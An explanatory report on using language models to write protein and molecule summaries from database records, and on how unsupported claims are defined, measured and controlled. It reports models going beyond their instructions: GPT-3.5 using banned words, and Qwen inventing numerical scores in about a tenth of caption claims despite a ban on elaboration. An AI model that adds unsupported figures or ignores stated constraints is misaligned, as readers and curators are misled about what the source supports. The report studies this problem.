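# Writing summaries and question-answer pairs from database records with language models: unsupported claims and how they are controlled

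## How a database record becomes text, and how the text can go beyond it

Scientific databases store information in labelled fields. A protein's entry, for example, has separate fields for the reaction it speeds up, the organism it comes from, and its length. Researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rewrite these entries as readable summaries and as question-answer pairs for training other models. The prose usually reads well, but a model may add statements that nobody can trace to the entry. Some of these additions are false. Even the true ones are a problem, because users trust a scientific database for letting them trace its claims to an experiment or a curator's decision.

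### Records, and the shortage of people to write them

A *record* is one database entry, made up of named *fields* that each hold a value. UniProt's *User Manual* (2025), the guide to the main public catalogue of proteins, includes an example record for human granzyme A, an enzyme that immune cells use to kill other cells. Separate fields hold its name, species and length (262 amino acids, the units from which cells build proteins), and a block of comments covers its function, reaction and place in the cell. Many comments end in a tag that points to publications. The comment on granzyme A's function cites four publications that readers can use to check it.

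Specialists called *curators* review and annotate the records in one part of UniProt, Swiss-Prot. Programs annotate the other part, TrEMBL, whose records curators have not yet reviewed. DDBJ (2026), the Japanese archive of gene sequences, listed 574,627 reviewed and 202,556,314 unreviewed records in UniProt's January 2026 release, about 350 unreviewed for each reviewed one. This count follows a reduction in unreviewed records. UniProt (2025) had announced that, starting with this release, it would keep them only if they belonged to a selected reference set for a species or carried experimental or other important data. By November the reviewed part had grown to 576,073 records, according to UniProt (2026), a net gain of 1,446 in nine months, and at that pace reviewing the rest would take more than 100,000 years.

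This is why automatic writing is appealing. UniProt already uses a language model, ProtNLM, to name protein functions, although *Biocuration Insights*, a digest of papers on database work, cautions that curators still need to validate such predictions. Automatic summaries address a related shortage, because even when a record's fields are complete, somebody has to turn them into a paragraph that a non-specialist can read.

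Model builders also turn records into text to get training data. In *PQA*, Carrami and Sharifzadeh (2024) wanted to train a model that takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and answers free-form questions about it. Swiss-Prot contains the facts for this but no questions, so they had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, write summaries and question-answer pairs from the records of about 257,000 proteins, creating a dataset called Pika-DS. In a later version of the paper, they report that a model trained on the summary sentences alone named the right cofactor (a helper molecule that an enzyme needs) for 1% of unseen proteins, compared with 54% for one trained on the pairs. Part of this difference came from learning how to answer a question, since adding a single control question, "Is this a real protein?", to the summaries raised the figure from 1% to 32%.

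### From fields to prose

Producing text from structured data is an old task called *data-to-text generation*. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) describes how the traditional systems worked. A program first chose which facts to mention, then ordered them, grouped them into sentences, picked the words, decided where a pronoun could replace a name, and assembled the result. Programmers wrote either rules for these steps or template sentences with slots for the values. The output was stiff, but anyone could trace a value from its field to its place in the sentence.

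A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by predicting one, appending it and predicting again. The user steers it with a *prompt*, which here contains the instructions and the fields of the record. A line such as "cofactor: pyridoxal 5'-phosphate" makes a sentence naming that molecule very likely. But what the model learned in training also shapes each prediction. Its knowledge that a certain enzyme occurs in bacteria is stored in the same numerical weights as its knowledge of English grammar, so users cannot turn off the biology and keep the grammar they need.

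Carrami and Sharifzadeh instructed GPT-3.5 to base its summary only on the information provided, to add nothing from its own knowledge, and not to speculate. They also banned padding words such as "several" and "various". Instructions like these are called *prompt constraints*. They are extra text in the prompt, which makes some continuations less likely without making any of them impossible.

### Faithful and factual

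The *source* is the material the model was given to write from, either the fields of a record or passages of text. A text is *faithful* if it contains only what the source supports, whether or not the source is right, and *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words synonyms. The survey distinguishes between them, and the distinction is useful for databases because records contain mistakes.

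"Hallucination" is the usual word for output that is unfaithful or nonsensical. Ji and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. Their example for data-to-text generation uses a table of basketball results in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A generated report that gives the team's record as 18–4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the report also says that Houston has won six of its last seven games, that claim is extrinsic, because no column in the table shows whether it is true.

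Plainer words work better for database text. An *unsupported statement* is one that a competent reader can neither find in the source nor infer from it. It may be true or false. A *contradiction* is an unsupported statement that conflicts with the source (the intrinsic case). A *speculative statement* is an inference or guess that goes beyond the source, with or without a hedge such as "may" or "probably".

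A hedge in a generated summary may come from the database record, because curators also hedge. For example, the rule for the enzyme alanine racemase in HAMAP (2005), a collection of rules for annotating families of microbial proteins, includes the remark "May also act on other amino acids." A summary that repeats this remark is faithful only if it keeps the "may". The same sentence is speculative in a summary written from fields that lack the remark.

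Researchers disagree about whether true additions do any harm. Ji and colleagues grant that they can help by providing background that makes a text more informative. They also report that most researchers distrust such additions because nobody can verify them from the source, and that tolerance is very low in data-to-text work in particular. If the text in a training set contains information missing from the data paired with it, a model trained on that set may learn to add things itself. Ji and colleagues consider this mismatch the main way in which data causes hallucination.

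### One record, line by line

The enzyme alanine racemase turns alanine, an amino acid, into its mirror image and back. Bacteria need the mirror form, D-alanine, for their cell walls. Carrami and Sharifzadeh illustrate the format of Pika-DS with one complete example, the alanine racemase that UniProt lists as A4VQM5. They print its fields, summary, question-answer pairs and a set of true-or-false labels. The verdicts in the right-hand column below come from comparing the printed fields with the printed text for this report.

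| Field | Generated text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cofactor: pyridoxal 5'-phosphate | The cofactor is pyridoxal 5'-phosphate | Faithful and true |
| Catalytic activity: EC 5.1.1.1, L-alanine = D-alanine | Converts L-alanine to D-alanine | Faithful, but half of the reaction is missing |
| Protein size: 358 aa, 38485 KDa | 358 amino acids, 38,485 KDa | Length correct; mass faithful and false |
| Functional domains: five items, two of which are functions | "Several" domains, including an "activity domain" | Faithful to a mislabelled field |
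| Taxonomy: Bacteria, Pseudomonadota, Gammaproteobacteria | Found in "various bacteria" | Unsupported and true |
| The same taxonomy field | The Pseudomonadota phylum "of the Gammaproteobacteria class" | Contradiction |
| No field for location | In membrane: False | Unsupported, probably true |

The mass is the clearest example of a false claim that matches the record. The record gives it as 38,485 kilodaltons (kDa), or thousands of daltons, for a protein of 358 amino acids. Tryptophan, the heaviest of the twenty standard amino acids, weighs about 204 daltons according to CalcTool, an online calculator for protein weights, so even a chain of 358 tryptophans would weigh at most 73 kDa. The recorded mass is about ten times what the longest protein in Swiss-Prot, a mouse protein of 35,213 amino acids, should weigh. The number makes sense in daltons, at 107.5 per amino acid. The protein weighs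 about 38.5 kDa, and the stray "K" was probably added when a script extracted the fields. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions and copied the wrong mass into the summary and an answer.

Comparing the text with the fields cannot catch this mistake, because the two agree. The model that Carrami and Sharifzadeh trained on the dataset also seems to have picked it up. One of its sample outputs gives a protein's mass as "54988 KDa", where the correct label was 55808. Their scoring rule takes the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted number and the true one, so the error here is about 0.006, close to perfect. A thousandfold error in the number itself would score 3, but the rule ignores units, so the wrong unit does not affect the score.

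The "functional domains" arose in a similar way. A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit. The extraction script put domains in the same field as entries from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of what proteins do. HAMAP lists both "alanine racemase activity" and "pyridoxal phosphate binding" as functions from that vocabulary. GPT-3.5 followed the field's heading and wrote of an "Alanine racemase activity domain", although the activity is something the protein does rather than a part of it.

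GPT-3.5 introduced the unsupported claim about "various bacteria" when it wrote the text. The record describes one protein from one organism, and its taxonomy field lists three nested groups to which that organism belongs. It contains nothing about how widely the enzyme occurs. The claim is still true, since a research abstract in Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, describes the enzyme as "ubiquitous amongst bacteria". GPT-3.5 either drew on its training or used a stock phrase, but as with true additions in general, nobody can tell which from the output.

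A small grid separates the two questions, whether the fields support a statement and whether it is true:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the fields** | The cofactor is pyridoxal 5'-phosphate | The protein weighs 38,485 kDa |
| **Not supported by the fields** | Alanine racemase occurs in various bacteria | The phylum Pseudomonadota is part of the class Gammaproteobacteria |

The statement in the bottom right corner reverses the order of the groups. Biologists divide a phylum into classes, and Gammaproteobacteria is a class within the phylum Pseudomonadota. The summary conflicts with the field, which lists the broader group first. A lenient grader might accept the phrase as clumsy wording. Both ranks are correct in the question-answer pairs for the same protein, so checking the pairs would not have revealed the error in the summary.

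Those ranks show that it can be hard to decide what counts as support. The words "phylum" and "class" don't appear in the field. GPT-3.5 added them, correctly, from what it had learned in training. The word "enzyme" doesn't appear in any of the printed fields either, yet in one pair the question is whether the protein can act as an enzyme and the answer is yes. Most biochemists would accept that answer as implied, because the number 5.1.1.1 belongs to a classification of reactions that enzymes carry out. Most biologists would recognise Pseudomonadota as a phylum. But biologists also know that alanine racemase is widespread in bacteria, and the line between what the record implies and what experts already know is unclear enough that two careful graders could draw it in different places.

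A generated text can also omit information that the record contains. The equals sign in the catalytic field means that the reaction runs both ways, and HAMAP uses the term "interconversion". The generated text gives only the direction from L-alanine to D-alanine, which is how the cell makes D-alanine. The text is still faithful, because faithfulness is defined as adding nothing and does not require completeness. But a reader who had only the summary would not learn that the enzyme also works in reverse.

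The summary in this example uses "various" and "several", which were both on the prompt's list of banned words. It may also have broken a rule by opening with "alanine racemase", the protein's official name in HAMAP. The prompt in the first version of the paper bans the name only from the question-answer pairs, while the prompt in the later version also bans it from the summary, and both versions print the same example. If the later prompt produced the summary, GPT-3.5 broke the rule, but the mistake would be understandable because none of the printed fields is labelled as a name and "Alanine racemase" is listed among the functional domains. A single example that two researchers picked for an appendix doesn't show how often any of this happens.

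### "Not stated" and "false"

The last line of the first table shows a different kind of addition. Carrami and Sharifzadeh also had GPT-3.5 answer short questions about each protein's place in the cell, and these answers serve as the answer key for testing models. For A4VQM5, the key gives False for the membrane, the nucleus and the mitochondria. The printed fields contain no location, so these answers turn missing information into negative claims.

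The denial is safe in two of the three cases, because bacteria have neither a nucleus nor mitochondria, and anyone who knows some biology can infer both answers from the taxonomy field. But bacteria do have membranes, and nothing in the fields rules out that this protein sits in one. It probably doesn't, since UniProt's record for another alanine racemase places that enzyme in the cytosol, the fluid interior of the cell. That information comes from the part of the Gene Ontology that covers location, which Carrami and Sharifzadeh left out when they selected their fields.

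The later version of their prompt allows UNKNOWN as an answer, along with YES and NO. Either GPT-3.5 answered NO where it should have answered UNKNOWN, or a later processing step turned UNKNOWN into False. In both cases the result is False, and the error is hard to spot because False, unlike an empty field, looks like a finding.

In database theory, the *closed-world assumption* treats any statement missing from a database as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a train timetable, where if no 9:15 to Geneva is listed, there is no such train. Protein records nearly always call for the open-world assumption, since a blank often means only that nobody has done the experiment or that no curator has read the paper yet.

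Lists have a milder form of the same problem. The cofactor field for A4VQM5 has one entry. In one sample output, the trained model names pyridoxal 5'-phosphate "and magnesium ions" for a protein whose answer key has only the first. The magnesium is an error if the field is a complete list, but if the field lists only what curators have recorded so far, the magnesium is an unsupported claim that may still be true. The field looks the same either way, so graders have to decide how to read it before they grade the answer.

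### Four ways to keep the text to the record

Developers can forbid additions in the prompt, as Carrami and Sharifzadeh did, and have an expert grade a sample of the output. They can let the model use its own knowledge and have curators review and correct its drafts. They can check each statement the model writes against the source and remove or repair any that it doesn't support. Or they can have an ordinary program write the factual sentences directly from the database fields and use the language model, at most, for the wording around them.

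## Forbidding the model to add anything

The main argument for forbidding all additions is that nobody can trace them to a source. A language model has no index of the documents it learned from, so a reader who doubts a fact it added from its training has to research that fact from scratch, even if it is true, and databases exist largely to save people that work.

Forbidding additions also protects the training data. The model that Carrami and Sharifzadeh trained on Pika-DS would have no way to tell a detail GPT-3.5 added from memory apart from a curated fact. If the detail could not be inferred from the protein's sequence, training would reward the model for producing it anyway. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference answers, so other models could be graded against its mistakes.

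A ban is also easy to apply at scale. The same few lines of instructions went out with all 257,167 records, while no team of experts could have read the roughly three million sentences and question-answer pairs that came back. But the ban excludes useful context, since even a true and helpful sentence about why a cofactor matters breaks the rule.

GPT-3.5 is a first-generation chatbot model from 2022. Far stronger models have long since replaced it, so its error rates are out of date. The design of the dataset and its checks is still worth studying closely, because later projects have made many of the same choices.

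### Choosing what the model gets to see

Carrami and Sharifzadeh started from the Swiss-Prot entries available on 14 August 2023. Removing proteins shorter than 30 amino acids left more than 548,000 proteins with 3.7 million fields. With a biochemist's guidance, they kept each protein's mass and length, the top three levels of its taxonomy, the reaction it catalyses, its cofactor, its sensitivity to pH and temperature, its subunits (the chains that make up the working protein), its location in the cell and its functional domains.

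Carrami and Sharifzadeh removed author names and submission dates as clutter. They seem to have made other exclusions because the dataset was meant to contain only properties that a model could infer from the protein's sequence. They criticise an earlier dataset, ProtDescribe, for including the molecules a protein interacts with in the cell, which don't meet this criterion. This probably explains why they dropped any subunit comment containing "interact", "associate" or "complex". The filter can remove too much, because a comment can use the word "complex" and still describe something that the sequence determines.

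Their list includes neither the protein's name nor the free-text comment on its function. Leaving these out helps enforce the ban, whether or not that was the intent, because a model has more trouble recalling facts about a protein it cannot identify. The protection is only partial, since a reaction number or domain name often identifies the protein, as "Alanine racemase" did in the record for that enzyme.

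Swiss-Prot holds many near-copies of a few much-studied proteins. If they had stayed in, they would have dominated the training, and a model could have scored well on a test protein by memorizing a close relative. Carrami and Sharifzadeh next filtered the proteins using UniProt's UniRef50 clusters, which group sequences that are at least 50% similar. They merged clusters that held variants of the same protein, then kept at most two proteins from each cluster. Because some entries are only fragments, they also removed sequences less than a quarter as long as the median for their cluster.

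They chose among the rest using gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive data shrink more than varied data when compressed, so an entry's compressed size roughly measures how much information it holds. They took the entry with the most information, then the one that added the most to it. This left proteins from 185,128 clusters, with 1.17 million fields, or between four and five fields per protein.

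### The prompt, clause by clause

GPT-3.5 received the fields of one protein and two tasks. The first task was to write a factual summary of at most 500 words, "based only on the provided information", that covered structure, location and taxonomy before function. The instructions for this task ended with "DON'T provide any extra information than what is stated in the input." The second task was to write a question-answer pair for each type of information, phrased to suit training a language model. Neither the summary nor the pairs could use the protein's name.

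Further rules applied to both tasks. "DON'T use any of your knowledge to add additional context or information" is meant to keep out material from the model's memory, and "DON'T add any speculative or unwarranted information" is meant to prevent guesses. The last prohibition, "AVOID using generic phrases or embellished terms", gives "highly", "several", "diverse" and "various" as examples. Each of these words can add a claim, as "various bacteria" did in the alanine racemase summary.

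Other clauses in the prompt required GPT-3.5 to use knowledge that was not in the record. Where a record lists many properties, the model was to give only "the canonical and crucial information", and identifying the canonical items requires some knowledge of biology. It was also to reduce enzyme reactions to "one or two of the generic classes". The field "L-alanine = D-alanine" does not name a class, so a model that classifies the reaction under isomerases, the enzymes that rearrange a molecule, has used its own knowledge. GPT-3.5 therefore had to apply what it knew without adding any of it, and the prompt does not explain how to distinguish the two.

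The prompt also lacks an instruction for missing fields. The model is instructed to give the location near the start of every summary, but some records have no location. In the alanine racemase example, GPT-3.5 correctly left it out.

The fields contain 10.8 million words in total, the summaries 22.5 million, and the questions and answers another 34.1 million. Part of the increase comes from the words needed to make full sentences, because the fields are terse and full of chemical names. Measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process, the summaries are only about 1.2 times as long as the fields. The average summary is just under 90 words, well below the limit, so GPT-3.5 did not pad its summaries to reach it.

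A separate prompt produced the one-word reference answers. Its eight questions are whether the protein is in the cell membrane, is a membrane protein, is in the nucleus, is in the mitochondria, binds DNA, binds RNA or is an enzyme, and what its cofactors are. This prompt contains none of the prohibitions, so GPT-3.5 was free to answer from memory, even though its answers would serve as the truth in later tests. It worked from the summaries as well as the fields, so an unsupported claim in a summary could pass into the answer key. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 answered "False" for alanine racemase's place in the membrane without any location field.

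### Revising the prompt until errors were rare

Carrami and Sharifzadeh developed their prompt wording by trial and error. In each round, GPT-3.5 processed the fields of 50 randomly chosen proteins, and an expert biochemist checked 100 summary statements, 100 question-answer pairs and 100 reference answers against the input. The biochemist counted outputs that were incorrect, of poor quality, or irrelevant (correct but unrelated to the protein's function). Carrami and Sharifzadeh then changed the prompt to address the worst problems and ran the next round. They aimed for at most one incorrect, two poor and two irrelevant items per 100 outputs of each kind.

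This procedure has an advantage over writing a prompt once, because the prohibitions are based on mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. However, a prompt that meets the target on one batch can do worse on the next.

For the finished dataset, a biochemist graded the text for 100 random proteins, 1,204 summary sentences and question-answer pairs in all.

| Label | Statements | Share of 1,204 | Target during revision |
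|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 5 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Poor quality | 21 | 1.7% | 2% |
| Irrelevant | 43 | 3.6% | 2% |

The share of irrelevant statements was nearly twice the target, but the shares for the other two labels were within their targets. Five of 660 reference answers were wrong. Two expert biologists found the pairs scientifically sound and close to what they would have written from the same fields, and they thought GPT-3.5's questions were more varied than their own would have been. This was a good result for an early chatbot model, even allowing for the uncertainty in a sample of 100 proteins.

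### What the labels could not record

But none of the three labels covers a statement that is true but absent from the record, which the prompt forbade. For example, a grader who reads "incorrect" as "false" would pass the claim that alanine racemase occurs in "various bacteria", while a grader who reads it as "not in the input" would count the claim as an error. The biochemist graded against the input during the revision rounds, which favours the stricter reading, but may well have hesitated to call a statement incorrect when they knew it was true. The 5 incorrect statements may therefore include all of the untraceable additions in the sample, or none of them. A fourth label, for claims that the grader believes but cannot find in the fields, would have settled this with little extra work.

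Grading against the input also hides mistakes in the input, such as the wrong unit in alanine racemase's mass. A second example in the paper suggests that the extraction script attached that unit to every record. If it did, the 100 graded proteins had about 100 wrong masses, many of which would appear in both a summary and an answer. The biochemist marked only 5 statements incorrect, so nearly all of the wrong masses must have passed because they matched the fields.

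The script is at fault here, and the ban worked as intended. But a ban can't catch errors in the record itself, because it forbids the model from using the outside knowledge that would show the record is wrong.

### Why errors in the pairs matter most

The model learned more from the question-answer pairs than from the summaries, and not only about cofactors. Carrami and Sharifzadeh tested this with a model that joins Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, to a program that encodes protein sequences. They trained it on four mixtures of text and asked it the control question, whether a protein is real, about both genuine and scrambled sequences.

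| Training text | Correct cofactor | Error in mass (powers of ten) | Yes/no location questions (F1) | Correct reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 1% | 4.54 | 0.00 | not given |
| Summaries and control question | 32% | 2.30 | 0.42 | 22% |
| Question-answer pairs and control question | 54% | 0.04 | 0.44 | 58% |
| All three | 57% | 0.04 | 0.57 | 53% |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An error of 2.30 in the mass column means a typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 200, and an error of 0.04 means it was wrong by about 10%.

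Training on summaries alone left the model no better than Phi-2 without any protein training, which named the right cofactor 3% of the time. Training on question-answer pairs improved the results, but mostly for questions the model had practised. The questions about mass and cofactor appear in the training pairs in exactly the same words as in the test. The yes/no questions about location never appear in that form, and on these the model trained on pairs scored 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the model trained on summaries with the control question. Adding the summaries to the pairs raised the score to 0.57, although that result varied more between training runs.

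Question-answer pairs are very good at teaching a model to answer particular questions, but they also teach it any mistakes in the answers. The dataset contains 1.71 million questions, of which only 98,000 are distinct. If the answers to a stock question about mass use the wrong unit, training repeats that error many times.

### Bans combined with requests to explain

Other groups have since given similar instructions to newer models. In *MolTextNet*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe about 2.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of compounds and their effects in laboratory tests. They supplied the model with a list of each molecule's chemical groups, computed properties, test results and estimated difficulty of synthesis.

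Zhu and colleagues' prompt has nine rules. The first calls for an analysis that "strictly describes observed data", and the eighth tells the model to "avoid unsupported or speculative links". But the third asks it to relate a molecule's structure to its solubility, its binding and the ease of making it. The input gives the molecule's chemical groups and the measurements, but the model has to explain how they are connected largely from its general knowledge of chemistry. Zhu and colleagues wanted these explanations, which they contrast with merely rephrasing the fields. One of their showcase descriptions mentions groups that "could enhance its biological activity against glycosidases", which are enzymes that split sugars. Unless the test results support this, it is a hedged guess of the kind the eighth rule forbids.

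The automated checks could not catch such guesses, because they only rejected descriptions that were too short, repeated themselves, or gave the wrong name or structure code for the molecule. Zhu and colleagues report no expert grading of the claims. A model pretrained on 300,000 of the descriptions did beat models pretrained on two older datasets in all ten tests of predicting molecular properties, but descriptions can improve a model's predictions even if some of their explanations are invented.

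ChEMBL expresses the strength of many test results on a logarithmic scale, and Zhu and colleagues converted these numbers into words before giving them to the model. Values between 5 and 8 became "slightly active". A compound that works at a concentration of 20 nanomolar scores 7.7 and gets this label, though most drug chemists would call it potent. A model that is faithful to its input will therefore understate the compound's strength.

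The other step concerns 401 molecules with too much data for a single prompt. GPT-4o-mini or the larger GPT-4o summarised the first batch of test results, then received that summary with the next batch and an instruction not to alter or omit the earlier content. The model's own text thus became part of its source, and the instruction protected any unsupported statement in the first summary from later correction.

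### Checks that look for gaps

Some chemistry projects focus more on omissions than on additions. *KnowMol* (2025) required GPT-4o to cover a molecule's composition "without missing any substructures", and three chemists assessed a random sample of 30 descriptions.

Cai, He and colleagues (2026), in *MolLangData*, used a more demanding test by asking whether a reader who had only a written description of a molecule could rebuild that exact molecule. To produce the descriptions, they extended a program that interprets systematic chemical names so that it wrote out every ring, side chain and attachment point as structured data. GPT-5.2 then turned the data into prose for 163,111 molecules. The prompt bans brand names, "trivial comments" and verbatim copies of the chemical name, but it has no general ban on outside knowledge and even instructs the model to "infer and expand" shorthand in the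 data.

Three language models first tried to reconstruct each molecule from its description, and a description passed if all three succeeded. Of the 2,000 descriptions in the sample, 1,256 passed this way. Experts with drawing software attempted the other 744, which took about 160 hours. In total, 1,972 descriptions (98.6%) were enough to reconstruct the right molecule. Cai and colleagues traced all 28 failures to GPT-5.2's wording, such as a misplaced side group, rather than the structured data.

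Rebuilding a molecule's structure from its description exposes both omissions and contradictions, while the Pika labels had no category for omissions. Rebuilding doesn't detect additions that leave the drawing unaffected. If GPT-5.2 had added that a molecule relieves pain, the chemists could have ignored the claim and still drawn the structure correctly.

### A direct count of untraceable claims

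*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of a ban on additions. To train a model that designs proteins from written descriptions, the team produced 52.4 million captions for about 1.8 million protein chains. Each chain had a list of up to 59 properties, taken from databases and papers or computed from the structure. For each caption, a program randomly selected properties from the list, usually only a few, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, an openly available model from Alibaba, turned them into prose.

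The prompt is much shorter than the one for Pika-DS and has no clauses that require the model to select or classify. Its central line is "Do not speculate, infer, or elaborate beyond the given information." In the printed example, Qwen received five facts about a protein and correctly reported four: the structural class, the four helices, the five strands, and that the protein works as a single unit. It left out the fifth, that the protein has no internal repeats.

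Lee and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compare 80 captions with their sources claim by claim. Claude could trace 804 of 895 claims to the source. The other 91, about 10% of the total and more than one per caption, had no basis in it. Most were invented numbers. When the source described two protein surfaces only as having "high shape complementarity" (a close fit), Qwen sometimes added a score such as 0.89. It might also replace an "extensive" contact area with a figure such as 3,700 square ångströms. Less often, it split a total into parts that the source did not list separately. Lee and colleagues told Claude to accept mild embellishment, so a stricter check would have counted more unsupported claims.

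This 10% and the 0.4% for Pika-DS measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 followed the instruction more closely. Lee and colleagues found these additions because they checked whether statements could be traced to their source. A biochemist looking for incorrect statements could easily have accepted the score of 0.89, which is quite plausible for a close fit.

Like the earlier check, theirs cannot detect errors in the source. Some source properties are statements that Qwen models extracted from research papers. Rules and a further model pass filtered these statements, but the check treated them as correct. If a Qwen model had extracted a statement incorrectly, a caption that repeated the error would have counted as fully traceable.

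*InstructPro2* (Novak, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduced the opportunity for additions by having a model write far less. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised each of the 49,677 entries in InterPro, a catalogue of protein families, domains and functional sites. Templates then combined up to three of these summaries into a description for each of 205.7 million proteins. There are on average more than 4,100 descriptions per InterPro entry, so a mistake in one summary could spread to thousands of proteins. But a team of curators could conceivably read all 49,677 short summaries, which would be impossible with 205.7 million separately written ones.

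For a smaller set of antibodies, Novak and colleagues enforced part of the ban in software instead of in the prompt. Their program labels a domain only if it overlaps by at least 80% with a feature annotated in UniProt, and the labels are "never inferred from model knowledge". For 15,124 antibody chains without a paired target, the program extracted each attribute with search patterns and lookup tables and used templates to write the descriptions. The researchers reviewed 400 examples by hand. The program found an explicitly named target for only 1,535 of the chains and left the target out of the other descriptions.

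## Letting the model use its own knowledge and having curators review

Many records have only a handful of fields, and a newcomer can't learn what a reaction does for the cell from a summary limited to those. A language model has usually learned enough biology to add this explanation. If a curator then checks the draft, readers get a more helpful text and the curator doesn't have to write it from scratch. InterPro, the catalogue of protein families and domains, has tried this on a large scale.

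### Families without a description

InterPro builds its entries from *signatures*, models that recognise the members of a protein family or domain from their sequences. A dozen other databases supply the signatures, and InterPro's curators add a name and a description. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, explain that this work had fallen behind for one supplier, PANTHER. None of its 15,693 signatures came with a description, so curators often had to write one from the research literature. Automated literature searches helped little, because papers rarely cite PANTHER's identifiers and many of its families have names like "Uncharacterised". But 70% of the PANTHER signatures still waiting for an entry matched at least one protein in Swiss-Prot.

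Blum and colleagues extracted the names of those proteins and the comments on their function, regulation and similarity to other proteins. They gave this material to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and told it to summarise the family's function using both the material and "the knowledge embedded in the model". Carrami and Sharifzadeh had forbidden the use of such knowledge in their prompt.

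InterPro published 5,491 of these descriptions in November 2023. Blum and colleagues report that most descriptions in a manually assessed subset received high ratings, but give no figures. At launch, InterPro (2023) warned that curators had reviewed "only a small selection" and advised readers to treat the descriptions as preliminary.

GPT-4 later wrote names as well, so InterPro could create whole entries automatically. InterPro added 3,887 of these entries over three releases: 3,316 for PANTHER families, 507 for families from NCBIFAM and 64 for groups from CATH-Gene3D. They made up nearly half of the 7,963 entries added since InterPro's previous report. Without them, about 46% of PANTHER's signatures would have belonged to an InterPro entry, instead of 67%.

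InterPro's help page *AI-generated descriptions* shows an example of the input given to GPT-4, for the RBM25 family. It lists one protein each from fission yeast, mouse and human, along with three Gene Ontology terms. All three proteins have a role in splicing, which cuts and rejoins RNA messages. The comments on the mouse and human proteins also mention cell death, and the human protein is linked to heart failure, but the yeast protein's comment mentions neither.

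GPT-4 therefore had to infer what holds for the whole family, which the input does not state. If it wrote that the family regulates cell death, it would extend a finding about two mammals to yeast and every other member. Forbidding it to add information would not solve this problem, because almost any sentence about a family goes beyond the facts about three of its members.

According to the help page, GPT-4 generally writes reasonably good summaries "when supplied with sufficient information from Swiss-Prot". This condition weakens the case for relying on the model's own knowledge. Swiss-Prot often has little on a family because few people have studied it, and in that case GPT-4's training data will have little on it too. The model's knowledge is therefore probably least reliable for the families on which Swiss-Prot has the least information.

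The help page describes how InterPro extracts the Swiss-Prot material but doesn't mention the model's own knowledge. Readers of the page could reasonably expect to find every generated statement in Swiss-Prot.

### How curators approve the text

Each AI-generated entry starts with the status "unreviewed". Paysan-Lafosse (2024) wrote in *Interpro 100* that curators "may review these entries in the future", but set no date. Curators can approve or amend an entry in their internal software, and the website shows the new status from the next release. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a curator updated a family's description and added a reference to a scientific paper. Review should work this way because readers can now follow the reference.

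According to InterPro's current website guide, if a curator verifies an entry and only adds references or corrects the grammar, the entry becomes "reviewed and updated" and keeps its AI tag. If the curator changes it significantly, it counts as curated and loses the tag. This is sensible for readers, but nobody can use the tags to measure GPT-4's accuracy. The drafts that needed the most repair leave the AI category, so the reviewed entries that remain make GPT-4 look more accurate than it was.

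The tag is also coarse, because InterPro (2024) flags a whole description if AI generated at least one of its paragraphs. Nothing marks which sentences are based on Swiss-Prot and which GPT-4 generated from its own knowledge, so a curator has to work this out for each one.

Curators have little time to review model-written text. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, put the number of full-time professional curators who maintain biological databases at roughly 100 to 200 worldwide. They support using language models for routine work as long as curators evaluate the results. But a program can write several thousand descriptions far faster than a few people can check them, so most of the text may stay unreviewed for years.

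InterPro has since added very few PANTHER families. The January *Release notes* (2026) from EMBL-EBI, the institute that runs InterPro, list 29 PANTHER signatures among the 2,891 added, and the June *Release notes* (2026) list 6 among 2,969. The notes give no reason, but InterPro may have run out of PANTHER families with enough information in Swiss-Prot.

### What five curators preferred

Blum and colleagues also tested whether a smaller, cheaper model could replace GPT-4. They took SciPhi-Mistral-7B-32k, an open model trained on scientific text, and trained it further on GPT-4's descriptions of 5,473 families. For 56 other families, they collected one description each from GPT-4, the original small model and the retrained one. Pairing the descriptions within each family gave 168 pairs, and five curators independently chose the description they preferred in each pair.

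| Comparison | Preference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 against the original small model | 81.7% for GPT-4 |
| Retrained small model against the original | 70.8% for the retrained model |
| GPT-4 against the retrained small model | 54.5% for GPT-4 |

Each comparison had 280 votes, five for each of 56 families. With that many votes, a split of 54.5% to 45.5% could easily be due to chance, so the curators may have had no real preference between GPT-4 and the model that imitates it.

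However, the curators saw only the two descriptions, without the Swiss-Prot information behind them. They could reject a claim they knew to be false, but couldn't check whether the input supported a plausible one. An unsupported sentence could also lead them to prefer a description by making it look more informative. The test therefore measured curators' preferences, not whether the descriptions were faithful to the input.

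This matters particularly for the retrained model. Wherever GPT-4 had added a fact from memory, the training text contained something that the prompt did not, which can teach a model to add facts of its own. A small model also stores less knowledge than GPT-4, so more of its additions are likely to be wrong. Showing the curators the Swiss-Prot comments next to each pair would have revealed such additions. InterPro does not use the small model on its website.

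### When the data are not enough

Some writing tasks can require outside knowledge, such as explaining what the columns of a database mean, because column names are often cryptic. *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance* (Wretblad, Holmström and colleagues, 2024) examined 798 columns from 11 databases. Two annotators judged that the names and contents were enough to explain about 70% of the columns. Another 27% were ambiguous, and 17 columns (2%), such as one named "A11", were impossible to explain without outside documentation.

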